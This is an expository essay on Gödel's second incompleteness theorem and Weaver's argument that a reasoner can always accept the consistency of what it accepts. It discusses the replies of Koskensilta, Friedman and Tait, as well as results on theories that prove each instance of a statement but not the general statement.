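# Accepting every instance without accepting soundness: Gödelian limits on a reasoner's reflection about itself

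## Theories, schemas and what it means to accept them

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, set limits on what a formal system of mathematics can prove. The second theorem shows that a consistent system containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Logicians and philosophers have argued ever since about what this means for a reasoner, an idealised thinker with no limits of time or memory, that reflects on its own principles. According to one tempting argument, such a reasoner can always get past the limit. If it accepts every statement in a collection, it should be able to notice that it does, and then conclude that the collection is consistent. In *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, the mathematician Nik Weaver used this argument against attempts to determine exactly how far a person with given views about the foundations of mathematics can reason.

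Whether the argument works depends on what a few words mean. Logicians have given exact meanings to "theory", "instance", "provable" and "consistent", but not to "accept".

### Peano arithmetic and its schema

A theory, written S below, is a set of axioms that a computer could list, together with everything that follows from them by logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* is slightly stricter. It requires a mechanical way to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom, and rules of inference that a machine can check. These requirements ensure that a machine can decide whether any finite sequence of formulas is a proof in S, so recognising a proof takes no insight.

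The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has a symbol for zero, a stroke ′ for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary, with "for every" and "there is" ranging over the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Seven axioms lay down elementary facts, for instance that x + 0 = x and that x + y′ = (x + y)′. On their own these seven make up a very weak theory called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. PA adds induction:

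if φ(0), and if φ(x) implies φ(x′) for every x, then φ(x) for every x.

The letter φ marks a blank and is not part of the language of arithmetic. Each formula put in the blank yields a different axiom, so PA has infinitely many axioms, though a machine can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them. A pattern of this kind is a schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Schema* (2008) defines as a template together with a rule for using it to specify a potentially infinite multitude of expressions, its instances. The template is not a sentence, so nobody can assert it, and it is neither true nor false, as the entry also observes. Since the template cannot be held true, a reasoner who accepts induction may accept the instances, or may accept the claim that all the instances are true. That claim is about sentences, and PA lacks the vocabulary to state it in full generality.

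Other schemas have a blank for a number, which is filled with a numeral, the number's standard name in arithmetic. A numeral is a zero followed by the right number of strokes, so the numeral for 3 is 0′′′. Given a formula φ(x), the schema yields the instances φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, one for each numeral. Here the language does contain a single sentence that covers all of them, the general statement "for every n, φ(n)". It implies each instance by one step of logic. There is no such step from the instances to the general statement, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of them. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) illustrates the difference with the digits of π. Let φ(n) be the statement that the first n digits contain no run of a hundred consecutive 9s. If this holds for a given n, a finite computation will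 confirm it. It could hold for every n without any uniform reason, and then a reasoner might be able to verify each instance and still have no proof of the general statement.

### Formulas and proofs as numbers

PA's subject is numbers, and on its face it has no means of discussing proofs. Gödel got round this with a code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through one version. Give every symbol a number, say 1 for "0" and 5 for "=". The formula 0 = 0 then corresponds to the sequence 1, 5, 1. Use the members of the sequence as exponents on successive primes and multiply:

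2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

Every number factors into primes in exactly one way, so we can also recover an expression from its number. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2. If 1 is the number of 0 and 2 is the number of the stroke, then 18 encodes the expression 0′. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number by the same method. Any other coding would do, as long as a machine can translate in both directions.

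Facts about symbols now correspond to facts about numbers. An arithmetical formula, usually written Prf(x, y), holds when x is the code of a proof in S of the formula whose code is y. Prov(φ), which is defined from Prf, is the arithmetical statement that some number is the code of a proof of φ. Con(S) is the arithmetical statement that no number is the code of a proof in S of 0 = 1. This is enough to express consistency because an inconsistent theory proves every formula, including 0 = 1.

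Arithmetic can also represent substitution. Given the code of φ(x) and a number n, a mechanical calculation yields the code of the formula with the numeral for n in place of x. This lets a theory state "for every n, φ(n) is provable" as a single sentence about infinitely many formulas.

A machine can always decide whether Prf holds between a given number and a given formula, since it only has to decode the number and check whether the steps prove the formula. No procedure decides Prov, the existence of such a proof, for every formula. A machine can check all the numbers in turn, but this search stops only if the formula has a proof.

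### What a finite check can settle

PA proves every true statement that a finite computation can verify. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 is written in numerals as 0′′ + 0′′ = 0′′′′. The axiom x + y′ = (x + y)′ moves a stroke outside the bracket, so using it twice turns the left side into (0′′ + 0)′′, and the axiom x + 0 = x finishes the calculation. Multiplication reduces to repeated addition in a similar way. The axioms also refute every false equation between particular numbers, because they imply that different numerals name different numbers. A claim about every x below 1,000 reduces to a thousand separate claims. If it is true that some number has a checkable property, however large that number is, PA can verify a particular example and infer that one exists.

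Logicians call claims of this last kind Σ₁ sentences. Each consists of "there is an x such that" followed by a condition that a finite calculation can check. The reasoning above doesn't use induction, so even Q proves every true Σ₁ sentence. *Robinson Arithmetic is Σ1-complete* (2013), a set of reading notes on Peter Smith's textbook, states this result.

Prov(φ) is itself a Σ₁ sentence, true exactly when a search for a proof of φ succeeds. So if S contains at least Q and proves φ, S also proves Prov(φ), and a reasoner working in S can confirm any proof it has found. But the statement that φ has no proof is about every number, and S may not prove it even if it is true. Con(S) is a statement of this kind. If it were false, someone could show this by producing a proof of a contradiction in S and checking it, but if it is true, no finite amount of checking establishes it.

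### The second incompleteness theorem

Two results carry most of the technical weight from here on. The diagonal lemma concerns any theory S that contains Q and any formula A(x) with one free variable. It provides a method for constructing a sentence D such that

S proves: D if and only if A(the code of D).

The construction works because every formula has a code number, and the numeral for that number can be substituted into the formula itself. Taking "x is not the code of a provable formula" for A yields Gödel's sentence, which is true if and only if S does not prove it. Popular accounts describe this sentence as asserting its own unprovability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution with that description, because the lemma shows only that S can prove the two sides equivalent in truth value, not that they have the same meaning.

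Let S be a consistent theory that contains PA, and let Con(S) be built in the standard way from a Σ₁ formula that picks out the axioms of S. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, in a form due to the logician Solomon Feferman, states that S does not prove Con(S).

Each hypothesis does some work. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including the false statement that it is consistent. The requirement of enough arithmetic excludes theories too weak to reason about proofs at all, though something well short of PA would do. The clause about how to build Con(S) looks like fine print, but the theorem fails without it. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised an alternative provability formula, on which φ counts as provable if it has a proof and no proof of its negation has a smaller code. For a consistent theory this picks out exactly the same formulas as Prov. Yet S can show that 0 = 1 is not provable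 in Rosser's sense. Some number k encodes a proof that 0 ≠ 1, which disqualifies every proof of 0 = 1 with a code above k, and the codes up to k are finite in number, so S can inspect them one by one. The theorem thus concerns a particular way of expressing consistency, the one that a reasoner would naturally mean by the word. (The conditions that a provability formula must meet come up again with Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's.)

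The theorem rules out only a derivation of Con(S) inside S, which is less than people often take from it. Adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives a theory that proves Con(PA) in one line, though not its own consistency. The theorem does not settle whether somebody could have a conclusive argument that S is consistent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that for many theories such an argument is perfectly possible. Getting from "this theory cannot prove it" to "this reasoner may not rationally accept it" therefore always takes a further premise about the reasoner.

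### Consistent but wrong

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, since a contradiction cannot be true, but the converse fails. The standard counterexample, which Koskensilta and McCullough (2008) discuss in a newsgroup exchange, is the theory T, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". Suppose, as nearly everyone does, that PA is sound.

Let T be PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA), which states that PA is inconsistent. T is consistent, because if it led to a contradiction, PA would refute the added axiom and so prove Con(PA), contradicting the second incompleteness theorem. T is also unsound, because the added axiom is false. T even proves its own inconsistency. The added axiom implies that 0 = 1 has a proof in PA, and T can prove that any such proof is also a proof in T, because T contains PA.

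This looks odd, but no contradiction results. T proves that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. For each particular number, T also proves that it does not encode such a proof, since this takes only a finite check, which always comes out negative. *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency* (2024) locates the apparent paradox in this mismatch between an existence claim and the absence of any example. This condition is called ω-inconsistency. Any structure in which all of T's axioms hold must contain extra elements beyond all the ordinary numbers, and one of these serves as the code.

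A consistent theory containing Q never proves a false statement of the form "for every n, φ(n)", where a finite calculation can check each φ(n). If such a statement is false, some particular n is a counterexample and the theory proves that it is, so a theory that also proved the general statement would be inconsistent. But a consistent theory can prove a false existence claim, as T does. Someone who has been persuaded only that a theory is consistent therefore does not yet have a reason to believe everything it proves.

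### Accepting infinitely many statements

Accepting a single statement seems to mean having considered it and being prepared to assert it. But PA has infinitely many theorems, and most are too long for anyone to write down. A reasoner with unlimited time could eventually reach any given theorem, but it would never have considered them all. If accepting a statement required having considered it, nobody would ever accept all the theorems of PA, or even all its axioms.

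In *Nik Weaver's conceptualism and the correctness of the Schütte-Feferman analysis*, a mailing-list reply to Weaver, the logician Aatu Koskensilta (2006) finds it unclear what it would mean for even a hypothetical person to accept infinitely many statements, and suggests that "presumably it means that there is a proof from principles acceptable to the person." Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare similarly count a sentence as one people can recognise as true if it is derivable in principle from other such sentences, however complicated the derivation. Here, too, a reasoner accepts a statement if it has, or could find, a proof from principles it holds. A reasoner that holds the axioms of PA thus accepts that m + n = n + m for two particular billion-digit numbers, even if it has never considered that pair.

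On this definition, acceptance is a relation between principles and statements, and it can hold without the reasoner being aware of it. This affects how to describe the gap in the tempting argument. Weaver considers, as one possible escape, a person who can see that each statement in a set has an acceptable proof but cannot go from there to accepting every statement. He finds it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs with that feature. If Koskensilta's definition is right, such a person is impossible, because accepting a statement consists in there being an acceptable proof of it. The person may still not accept the further, single statement that all the statements in the set are true, or that they are consistent together. Accepting that statement requires a separate proof, which the proofs of the individual statements may not supply.

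Koskensilta would prefer to drop the imaginary people and ask only which principles are acceptable on the basis of which others. That is cleaner, but it leaves open what the starting principles are, and "I accept PA" does not specify them. If the reasoner's principles are exactly the axioms of PA, it accepts exactly the theorems of PA, and Con(PA) is not among them. Koskensilta reads PA more broadly when he describes the views at issue between him and Weaver. He replaces the induction schema with an informal principle that begins "For whatever properties P there are of natural numbers", which also covers properties that the language of arithmetic cannot express, such as being the code of a true arithmetical sentence. Using that property, a reasoner can argue by induction on the length of proofs that every theorem of PA is true, and so conclude that PA is consistent.

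## The argument that a reasoner must be able to go beyond everything it accepts

Logicians have tried to determine exactly which theorems somebody with a given view of mathematics can reach. Such an analysis usually ends with a theory S and the claim that S contains everything the person would accept, at least among the statements of a certain language. Weaver, in *Predicativity beyond Γ₀*, raises an objection that applies to any claim of this form, although his own target is one particular limit, the infinite ordinal number Γ₀. Split into steps, the objection goes like this:

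1. The reasoner accepts each member of S.
2. The reasoner can see that it accepts each member of S.
3. Seeing this, the reasoner accepts that all members of S are true.
4. The reasoner therefore accepts Con(S).

But S does not contain Con(S), so S was not everything the reasoner accepts.

The objection is awkward for anyone who proposes S as the limit, because they have already asserted premise 1. Weaver asks why the reasoner could not also arrive at the analyst's description of the reasoner.

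The move from 3 to 4 is short because soundness implies consistency. The reasoner doesn't need a general notion of truth to make it. As Weaver points out in his later paper on rational agency, consistency is in effect one case of the schema "if A is provable in S, then A", the one where S refutes A.

### What the conclusion needs from Gödel

The claim that S does not contain Con(S) comes from the second incompleteness theorem, so the argument depends on the theorem's hypotheses. A computer must be able to list the axioms of S, S must be consistent and contain enough arithmetic, and Con(S) must express consistency in the standard way.

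Suppose a reasoner accepted exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. No computer can list these sentences, and no arithmetical formula picks out their codes. The reasoner may be sure that everything it accepts is true, but there is no arithmetical sentence expressing the consistency of what it accepts for it to add. The objection therefore works only against limits that a machine could generate. This restriction matters little in practice, since the analysts propose a formal theory.

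If S is inconsistent, it already contains every sentence, so there is nothing beyond it to accept. As for arithmetic, Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication proves or disproves every sentence of its own language. That language is too weak to describe proofs, so a reasoner could accept the theory and be certain of its consistency without having any further sentence of the language to accept.

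If S meets all the hypotheses, the reasoner can add Con(S) to it, and the argument then applies to the enlarged theory. If premises 2 and 3 held whenever premise 1 did, no theory could contain exactly what a consistent reasoner accepts. The logician Harvey Friedman treats this generality as a warning sign. In *Weaver's error?* (2006), he writes that an objection of this kind can be raised against any proposed closed-ended analysis of anything, and he reports that Feferman made a similar point to Weaver. But an argument can apply widely and still be correct. If this one fails, at least one of its premises is false, and which one may vary from reasoner to reasoner.

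### Four ways out

Weaver himself lists four ways to resist.

The reasoner may be unable to recognise S as a legitimate set. Weaver's example is a finitist, someone who admits only finite objects, faced with an infinite S. The finitist cannot survey all members of S and notice that it accepts them, so premise 2 fails. This is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the program that lists the axioms of S is a finite object. The finitist can study the program, and can understand Con(S) as the claim, about any given number, that it does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. Anyone who raises this objection therefore still has to explain why the finitist could not come to accept Con(S) in some other way.

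Alternatively, the language may be unable to express the consistency of S, which stops the argument at step 4. The reasoner may well believe that S is consistent, but it cannot state this belief in the language, and the analyst claimed only to have found everything the reasoner accepts in that language. Presburger's theory is an example. This obstacle does not arise once S contains PA, because Con(S) is then a sentence of its language.

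Perhaps the reasoner sees that each member of S has a proof it would accept, but cannot get from there to accepting them all. In that case premise 3 fails. Weaver finds this gap hard to imagine, and on Koskensilta's definition of acceptance it concerns only the single statement that all members of S are true. Formal theories commonly have such a gap, as Löb's theorem will show, but showing that a reasoner must have it too requires a further argument.

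The remaining possibility is that some special limitation in the reasoner's beliefs keeps it from grasping the validity of S as a whole, even though it can accept each statement separately. The analyst sees that the reasoner would accept every member of S, but the reasoner does not see this, so premise 2 fails. According to Weaver, defenders of Γ₀ generally answer him this way.

In an endnote, Weaver considers one more reply, that we may only believe, and not know, that the reasoner would accept every member of S. The reasoner could then share our belief without being sure enough to assert Con(S). Weaver thinks this reply works only if the doubt concerns infinitely many principles at once. Doubt about which of two versions of a philosophy the reasoner holds, or about whether it accepts a particular principle, would not help, because the reasoner can settle such questions for itself.

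Gödel held a view of this sort about human mathematicians. In the manuscript of a lecture for Christmas 1951, quoted in *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he allows that a finite rule might produce every axiom that people find evident. He adds that we could know at most with "empirical certainty" that all these axioms are true, for example by generalising from a sufficient number of instances. People would then believe in the consistency of their own mathematics much as they believe in a law of physics. If accepting a statement requires a proof, this kind of belief is not acceptance, and the argument stops before step 4.

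### Measurable cardinals

Koskensilta calls the general objection "largely a red herring". He argues that an outsider can easily know that someone accepts every member of a set, even if that person has no reason to accept anything about the set as a whole. His example uses set theory, with Weaver as the reasoner.

The standard axioms of set theory go by the name ZFC. A measurable cardinal is a certain kind of infinite size, so large that ZFC, if it is consistent, cannot prove that any set has it. Some set theorists accept the existence of measurable cardinals as a further axiom. Write ZFC+MC for ZFC with this axiom added, and let C(n) be the statement

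n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction from ZFC+MC.

Koskensilta believes that measurable cardinals exist. He therefore takes ZFC+MC to be consistent and concludes that C(n) is true for every n. PA can then prove each C(n) by a finite check, and Weaver accepts PA. So Koskensilta can infer that Weaver accepts each C(n).

The general statement "for every n, C(n)" is Con(ZFC+MC), and nothing in this gives Weaver a reason to accept it. PA doesn't prove it, because Con(PA) follows from it in PA. Weaver might in principle have some other ground for accepting it, but the obvious one is a belief in measurable cardinals, which he doesn't need in order to accept the instances.

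Step 4 requires only that Weaver accept that the statements C(n) are consistent with one another, but whether he can see this depends on how he knows the set of them. If Koskensilta is right, each C(n) is a theorem of the weak theory Q, and hardly anyone doubts that Q is consistent. Weaver would therefore have no trouble accepting that the set is consistent if he knew it as "certain theorems of Q". But he knows it only as the set of all the C(n), so he would first have to know that they are all theorems of Q. If ZFC+MC were inconsistent, some number k would encode a proof of a contradiction, C(k) would be false, and Q would refute it. The set of all the C(n), taken together with Q, would then be inconsistent.

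Premise 2 fails. Weaver can check any number n and, if Koskensilta is right, will find that C(n) holds. But to know in advance that he will accept every C(n), he would have to know that no check will ever fail, and this is again Con(ZFC+MC). Someone who doubts that ZFC+MC is consistent should also doubt that Weaver accepts every C(n), since one of them might be false. Koskensilta can assert premise 1 only because he holds a principle that Weaver does not, and reaching step 4 would require the same principle.

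The example shows that our grounds for saying that a reasoner accepts each member of S may be unavailable to that reasoner. In such a case, an outsider with stronger assumptions can predict what the reasoner will accept. The reasoner has made no mistake and has not overlooked a consequence of its beliefs.

Koskensilta adds that a reasoner can consistently think that everything provable from its own principles is true. Gödel's theorem does not forbid this, because the thought does not tell the reasoner that any particular theory is consistent. For that, the reasoner would also need to know that it can prove all the theory's theorems, which again depends on what it knows about its own acceptances.

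In his reply on the mailing list the next day, *Nik Weaver's conceptualism and the correctness of the Schütte-Feferman analysis*, Weaver (2006) calls the point correct about "this sort of difficulty in general" but denies that it affects his own case. Koskensilta had already granted that Weaver's case was different.

### When the reasoner knows the recipe

The difference lies in how the analyst establishes premise 1. Koskensilta inferred it from a belief about infinite sets. Weaver observes that the most direct way is to show how the reasoner would prove each member of S, and the defenders of Γ₀ do this with a recipe that produces the proofs one after another. If the recipe uses only steps that the reasoner accepts, it is puzzling how we could see that the reasoner would accept every proof when the reasoner itself could not see this.

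A recipe alone is not enough. The measurable cardinal example also has one: take n, check whether it encodes a proof of a contradiction, and write out the check as a proof in PA. Weaver understands these instructions but has no assurance that they will yield a proof of C(n) for every n.

Weaver has something stronger in mind. In the cases he discusses, there is, at least intuitively, a single proof that takes the reasoner from each statement to the next, for every n. One example from arithmetic is 0 + n = n. The axioms give x + 0 = x, so the general statement 0 + n = n needs a proof. For n = 0 it is an instance of the axiom. If it holds for n, then 0 + n′ = (0 + n)′ = n′, so it holds for the next number as well. Someone could repeat this step a million times to prove 0 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,000. But because the step is the same each time, a reasoner who accepts induction can conclude at once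 that 0 + n = n for every n, without reflecting on its own acceptances.

The defence from a hidden ground no longer works for reasoners of this kind. An analyst who grants the reasoner both the step and induction cannot also claim that it accepts only the instances.

But induction is essential here. Q, which lacks it, proves 0 + n = n for each numeral n and proves the step from n to n′ in general, yet it does not prove that 0 + n = n for every n. A reasoner with exactly the principles of Q would be in the position that Weaver finds so hard to believe.

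An analogy by the philosopher Xing Taotao (2006), in a message to the same thread, has the same problem. Xing imagines an Achilles whose only idea of distance is what he can cover on foot. Achilles takes steps of length 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. He can always take another, and only somebody with a wider view can see that he will never get past 1. Xing means this to illustrate a reasoner whose limit can be seen only from outside. But if Achilles knows that each step is half the length of the one before, and can do induction, he can work out that after n steps he has covered 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is always less than 1. The analogy works only because Xing supposes that Achilles has no way of thinking about distance except by walking.

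### How much induction, and with which concepts

The philosopher William Tait has defended a more serious candidate for such a reasoner. On his analysis, finitist mathematics coincides with the theory of primitive recursive functions. Roughly, these are the functions we can build by repeating simpler ones a number of times fixed in advance. Let f₀(n) = n + 1, and let each later function apply the one before it n times, starting from n. Then f₁(n) = 2n and f₂(n) = n × 2ⁿ, so f₂(3) is 24, while f₃(3) already has about 121 million digits. Every function in the sequence is primitive recursive, and the same rule produces each one from the one before. But the function that takes n to fₙ(n), a version of the Ackermann function, outgrows them all and is not primitive recursive.

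By Weaver's reasoning, a finitist who understands how to get from each function to the next should be able to grasp the whole sequence and so accept the Ackermann function. Friedman raised this parallel in the dispute. Weaver (2006), in *"Refutation" of the Feferman-Schutte analysis of predicativism*, quotes him as saying that "you can see the Ackermann function from below", that Tait has a defence, and that the attack can then resume. For Friedman, such disputes differ in their details but always have the same flavour. Weaver insists that his own criticism depends on details specific to Γ₀.

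Tait can reply on mathematical grounds. The proof that every function in the sequence always yields a value uses induction on k for the statement "for every n, fₖ(n) has a value". This statement is about all numbers n, but primitive recursive arithmetic, the theory Tait identifies with finitism, allows induction only for statements that a finite calculation can decide for each number. So a reasoner can have induction, understand the step and still be unable to draw the general conclusion, because its induction does not extend to this statement. Whether finitists have to stop there is debatable, but the position seems coherent. Weaver's rejoinder therefore works only if the reasoner accepts induction for the statements on which the recipe operates.

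The argument also needs the reasoner to have the concepts we use to recognise the recipe as uniform. Koskensilta (2006), in a reply titled *"Refutation" of the Feferman-Schutte analysis of predicativism*, argues that the reasoner lacks them in the case of Γ₀. It can make sense of each application of the recipe, but we rely on a general notion that it rejects to see that the applications all follow one pattern. If so, the case would again resemble that of the measurable cardinals, except that the outsider's extra knowledge would be a concept instead of an axiom.

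Koskensilta and Friedman both add that a reasoner may follow a rule without accepting it as a general principle. Koskensilta's example is modus ponens, the rule that from A and "if A then B" one may infer B. Someone might accept B whenever they accept A and "if A then B", yet not accept the general statement that this inference is valid for all A and B. Weaver anticipates this and points out that someone with no general grasp of modus ponens could accept a set of axioms without being entitled to conclude that everything provable from them is true. That person could not affirm the soundness of any theory, whereas the analyses Weaver criticises assume that their reasoner can do so repeatedly.

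Tait (2006), in the thread on Weaver's conceptualism, maintained that every deduction in a system can be valid under some conception of mathematics without the general statement of their validity being valid, and that nobody should exclude this in advance. Weaver (2006), replying in *Feferman-Schutte*, agreed but differed on who has to do the explaining. In a message to Koskensilta the same day, also headed *Feferman-Schutte*, he wrote that a defender has to produce a coherent set of beliefs that would lead someone to accept every instance and not the general statement, and that observing that the instances fail to imply the general statement is not enough.

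That demand seems fair to make of anyone who claims to know exactly where a reasoner stops. It is weaker than Weaver's original argument, whose four steps were supposed to show that no such limit is possible, because it leaves open that somebody will describe a reasoner who has one. A known recipe can also fall short in another way, since a theory may prove that each instance has a proof without proving the general statement.

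## Proving every instance without proving the general statement

A reasoner may be able to prove every statement in a collection, and even prove that it can, without being able to prove the one statement that covers them all. Let S be a theory that contains PA, let φ(x) be a formula, and compare three claims:

- For each number n, S proves φ(n).
- S proves "for every n, φ(n) is provable in S".
- S proves "for every n, φ(n)".

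If S proves the general statement, the other two claims follow. One step of logic leads from "for every n, φ(n)" to any particular φ(n), and S can prove that this step is always available. Each converse inference fails for some theory and some formula.

### Consistency, one number at a time

Let φ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S, and suppose that S is consistent. S proves each φ(n), because a finite check settles it. S does not prove "for every n, φ(n)", because that is Con(S). But S does prove that each φ(n) is provable. In his paper on rational agency, Weaver gives a short argument for this, which he carries out inside S:

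1. Take any number n. Either it codes a proof of 0 = 1 in S or it does not.
2. Suppose it does not. A finite calculation confirms this, and S contains enough arithmetic to turn the calculation into a proof of φ(n).
3. Suppose it does. Then S proves 0 = 1, and everything follows from a contradiction. Adding a few lines to the proof coded by n therefore gives a proof of φ(n).
4. In both cases S proves φ(n). Since n was arbitrary, φ(n) is provable for every n.

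The argument uses only elementary facts about finite sequences of symbols, so S can prove its conclusion. In *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Grobner (2026) gives the details and shows that a theory much weaker than PA is enough.

In step 3, φ(n) is both provable and false. This never happens if S is consistent, but S cannot prove that it never happens. To get from "φ(n) is provable" to φ(n) for an arbitrary n, the reasoner would have to rule out the case in step 3, and ruling it out for every n amounts to proving Con(S). Weaver concludes that no consistent theory of this sort can always prove "for every n, φ(n)" when it proves that every φ(n) is provable. This is a problem for machines that act only on what they can prove.

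Here the tempting argument fails at premise 3. A reasoner who knows that its principles are exactly the axioms of S can tell in advance that it will be able to prove every φ(n), but it still cannot conclude that they are all true. In Koskensilta's example, premise 2 was false, because the reasoner could not tell in advance that it would accept every statement about measurable cardinals.

### What a proof of provability is worth

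For formulas that a finite calculation can check, there is an exact answer to the question of when S proves that every instance is provable. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that this happens precisely when S proves

if Con(S), then for every n, φ(n).

For one half of the proof, suppose every φ(n) is provable and S is consistent. If some φ(n) were false, S would both prove and refute it, contradicting S's consistency. So every φ(n) is true. The other half repeats the two cases above. If φ(n) is true, the check yields a proof of it. If φ(n) is false, the conditional implies that S is inconsistent, so S proves φ(n).

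For the consistency instances, the conditional is "if S is consistent, then S is consistent", which S unsurprisingly proves. The four-step argument above gives no reason to trust S, because it would work equally well if S were inconsistent.

Gadsby's result also shows that a theory may prove every instance without proving that every instance is provable. One example is the set of statements, one for each number n, that n does not code a PA proof that PA is inconsistent. If PA is sound, it proves all of them. If it also proved that it could prove all of them, then PA plus Con(PA) would prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The logicians Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each noticed this in 2019. The statements C(n) about measurable cardinals are a similar case. To prove that it could prove all of these, PA would have to prove "if PA is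 consistent, then ZFC+MC is consistent". It does not, because the consistency of ZFC+MC implies that of PA plus Con(PA).

The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck gives an example from number theory in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, a 2019 mailing-list message. According to the ternary Goldbach conjecture, every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Mathematicians now appear to have a proof, so we know that PA proves each instance. This gives us no reason to believe that PA proves that it proves each instance.

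Conversely, a theory can prove that all instances are provable even though it proves none of them. The theory T from earlier, PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, proves its own inconsistency, so it also proves that every sentence is provable in T, including every sentence of the form n ≠ n. But T is consistent, so it proves no sentence of that form. This cannot happen in a theory that proves no false existence claims.

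### A model with extra numbers

If φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all true in the ordinary natural numbers, then the general statement "φ(n) for every n" is true there too. But PA's axioms also hold in other structures, and PA proves a sentence only if it holds in all of them.

Every consistent theory has a model, which is a structure in which all its axioms hold. The theory T is consistent, so it has a model M. M contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. With PA in place of S, PA proves φ(n) for each of these numbers, so each φ(n) holds in M. But the sentence "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA" also holds in M, so M contains an element c that satisfies the formula for such a code. c cannot be any of the ordinary numbers, so it is an extra element, larger than all of them.

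Every extra element has a predecessor that is also extra, so there is no smallest extra element. The ordinary numbers in M therefore include 0 and the successor of every ordinary number, but they do not make up all of M. Induction still holds in M for every property that a formula of arithmetic expresses, so no formula is true in M of exactly the ordinary numbers. The sentence "for every n, φ(n)" is false in M because n also ranges over c, and φ is false of c.

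The statement that every φ(n) is provable also holds in M. The "proof" of φ(c) is c with a few lines added, as in step 3. Neither c nor this extension corresponds to an actual finite sequence of formulas.

### PA and its fragments

So far, each instance could be verified by calculation, and S's proof that the instances are provable relied on a trick. In a stronger example, each instance is itself a substantial theorem.

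PAₙ is PA with induction only for formulas with at most n blocks of quantifiers. A block is a run of "for every" or a run of "there is", counted once the quantifiers are at the front of the formula and ignoring bounded ones such as "for every y below x". "There is a prime larger than x" has one block, and "for every x there is a prime larger than x" has two. These fragments grow with n and together make up PA. For each n, PA proves Con(PAₙ), and PA also proves that all these statements are provable in PA. But it does not prove the general statement "for every n, PAₙ is consistent". PA can prove that any proof in PA uses finitely many axioms and so belongs to some PAₙ. If it also proved the general statement, it would therefore prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

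The proof of Con(PAₙ) starts from the most natural reason for believing a theory consistent. The axioms are true, the rules of inference preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is not true, so no proof ends in 0 = 1. Stating this argument in arithmetic requires a formula True(x) that holds of exactly the codes of true sentences. Alfred Tarski showed that no such formula exists. If one did, applying the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x) would yield a sentence D that is true if and only if it is not true.

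Arithmetic can define truth for sentences of limited complexity, using formulas that logicians call partial truth definitions. If every quantifier in a sentence is bounded, a finite calculation decides whether the sentence is true, and an arithmetical formula Tr₀ can describe that calculation. The next formula, Tr₁, covers sentences with one unbounded quantifier in front. It holds of "there is an x such that ψ(x)" exactly when Tr₀ holds of ψ(k) for some number k, and "for every" works the same way. We can continue like this for any fixed number n of blocks of quantifiers, and for each sentence φ with at most n blocks, PA proves that Trₙ holds of φ if and only if φ. But each new definition needs a further quantifier, so Trₙ is about as complex as the sentences it covers.

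With such a definition, the natural argument works for PAₙ. A proof may contain formulas more complex than its axioms, but PA proves that any proof of 0 = 1 can be rearranged to avoid them. A single truth definition, a little above level n, then covers every line of the rearranged proof. PA proves that the axioms are true under this definition, that the rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. It follows by induction on the number of lines that no proof in PAₙ ends in 0 = 1.

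The last step uses induction for a formula that contains the truth definition, so the proof of Con(PAₙ) uses induction beyond level n. No proof can avoid this, since by Gödel's theorem PAₙ does not prove its own consistency once n is at least 1. A single program writes all these proofs, and PA proves that the program works. But the proofs need more of PA's induction axioms as n grows. A proof of the general statement would use only the axioms of some fragment PAₘ, so PAₘ would prove Con(PAₘ).

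A reasoner with full induction might try to prove the general statement by induction on n. This requires a proof that, for every n, if PAₙ is consistent, then so is PAₙ₊₁. PA proves this step for each particular n, because it proves outright that PAₙ₊₁ is consistent, but it does not prove the step for all n, or the general statement would follow. For 0 + n = n, by contrast, a single proof covered every step. So a uniform recipe can produce a proof for each n, and the reasoner can know that it always works, even though the proofs rely on stronger and stronger principles.

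Con(PAₙ) holds in the model M for every ordinary n, so the "proof" that c codes is not a proof in any of these fragments. It must use an induction axiom whose number of quantifier blocks is larger than every ordinary number, so it is not a real proof in PA.

In *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025), the logician Sergei Artemov uses this growth as the dividing line. If PA proves that every φ(n) has a proof in one particular finite part of PA, then it also proves "for every n, φ(n)". Gadsby had observed this earlier. It holds because, for each finite part of PA, PA proves that whatever the part proves is so. PA itself must prove that the proofs lie in that part. In the two-case argument for Con(PA), the proofs that actually occur all belong to the weak theory Q, because the second case never arises. PA cannot prove that it never arises, so it cannot prove the general statement this way.

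The same pattern occurs outside logic, in Goodstein sequences. Each sequence begins with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. Replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term, replacing every 3 with 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after that, and so on. The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence starting from 4 also reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 120 million digits. For each starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0, and Gadsby lists this among the cases where PA also proves that every starting number has such a proof in PA. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove that all the sequences reach 0.

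### Artemov's selector proofs

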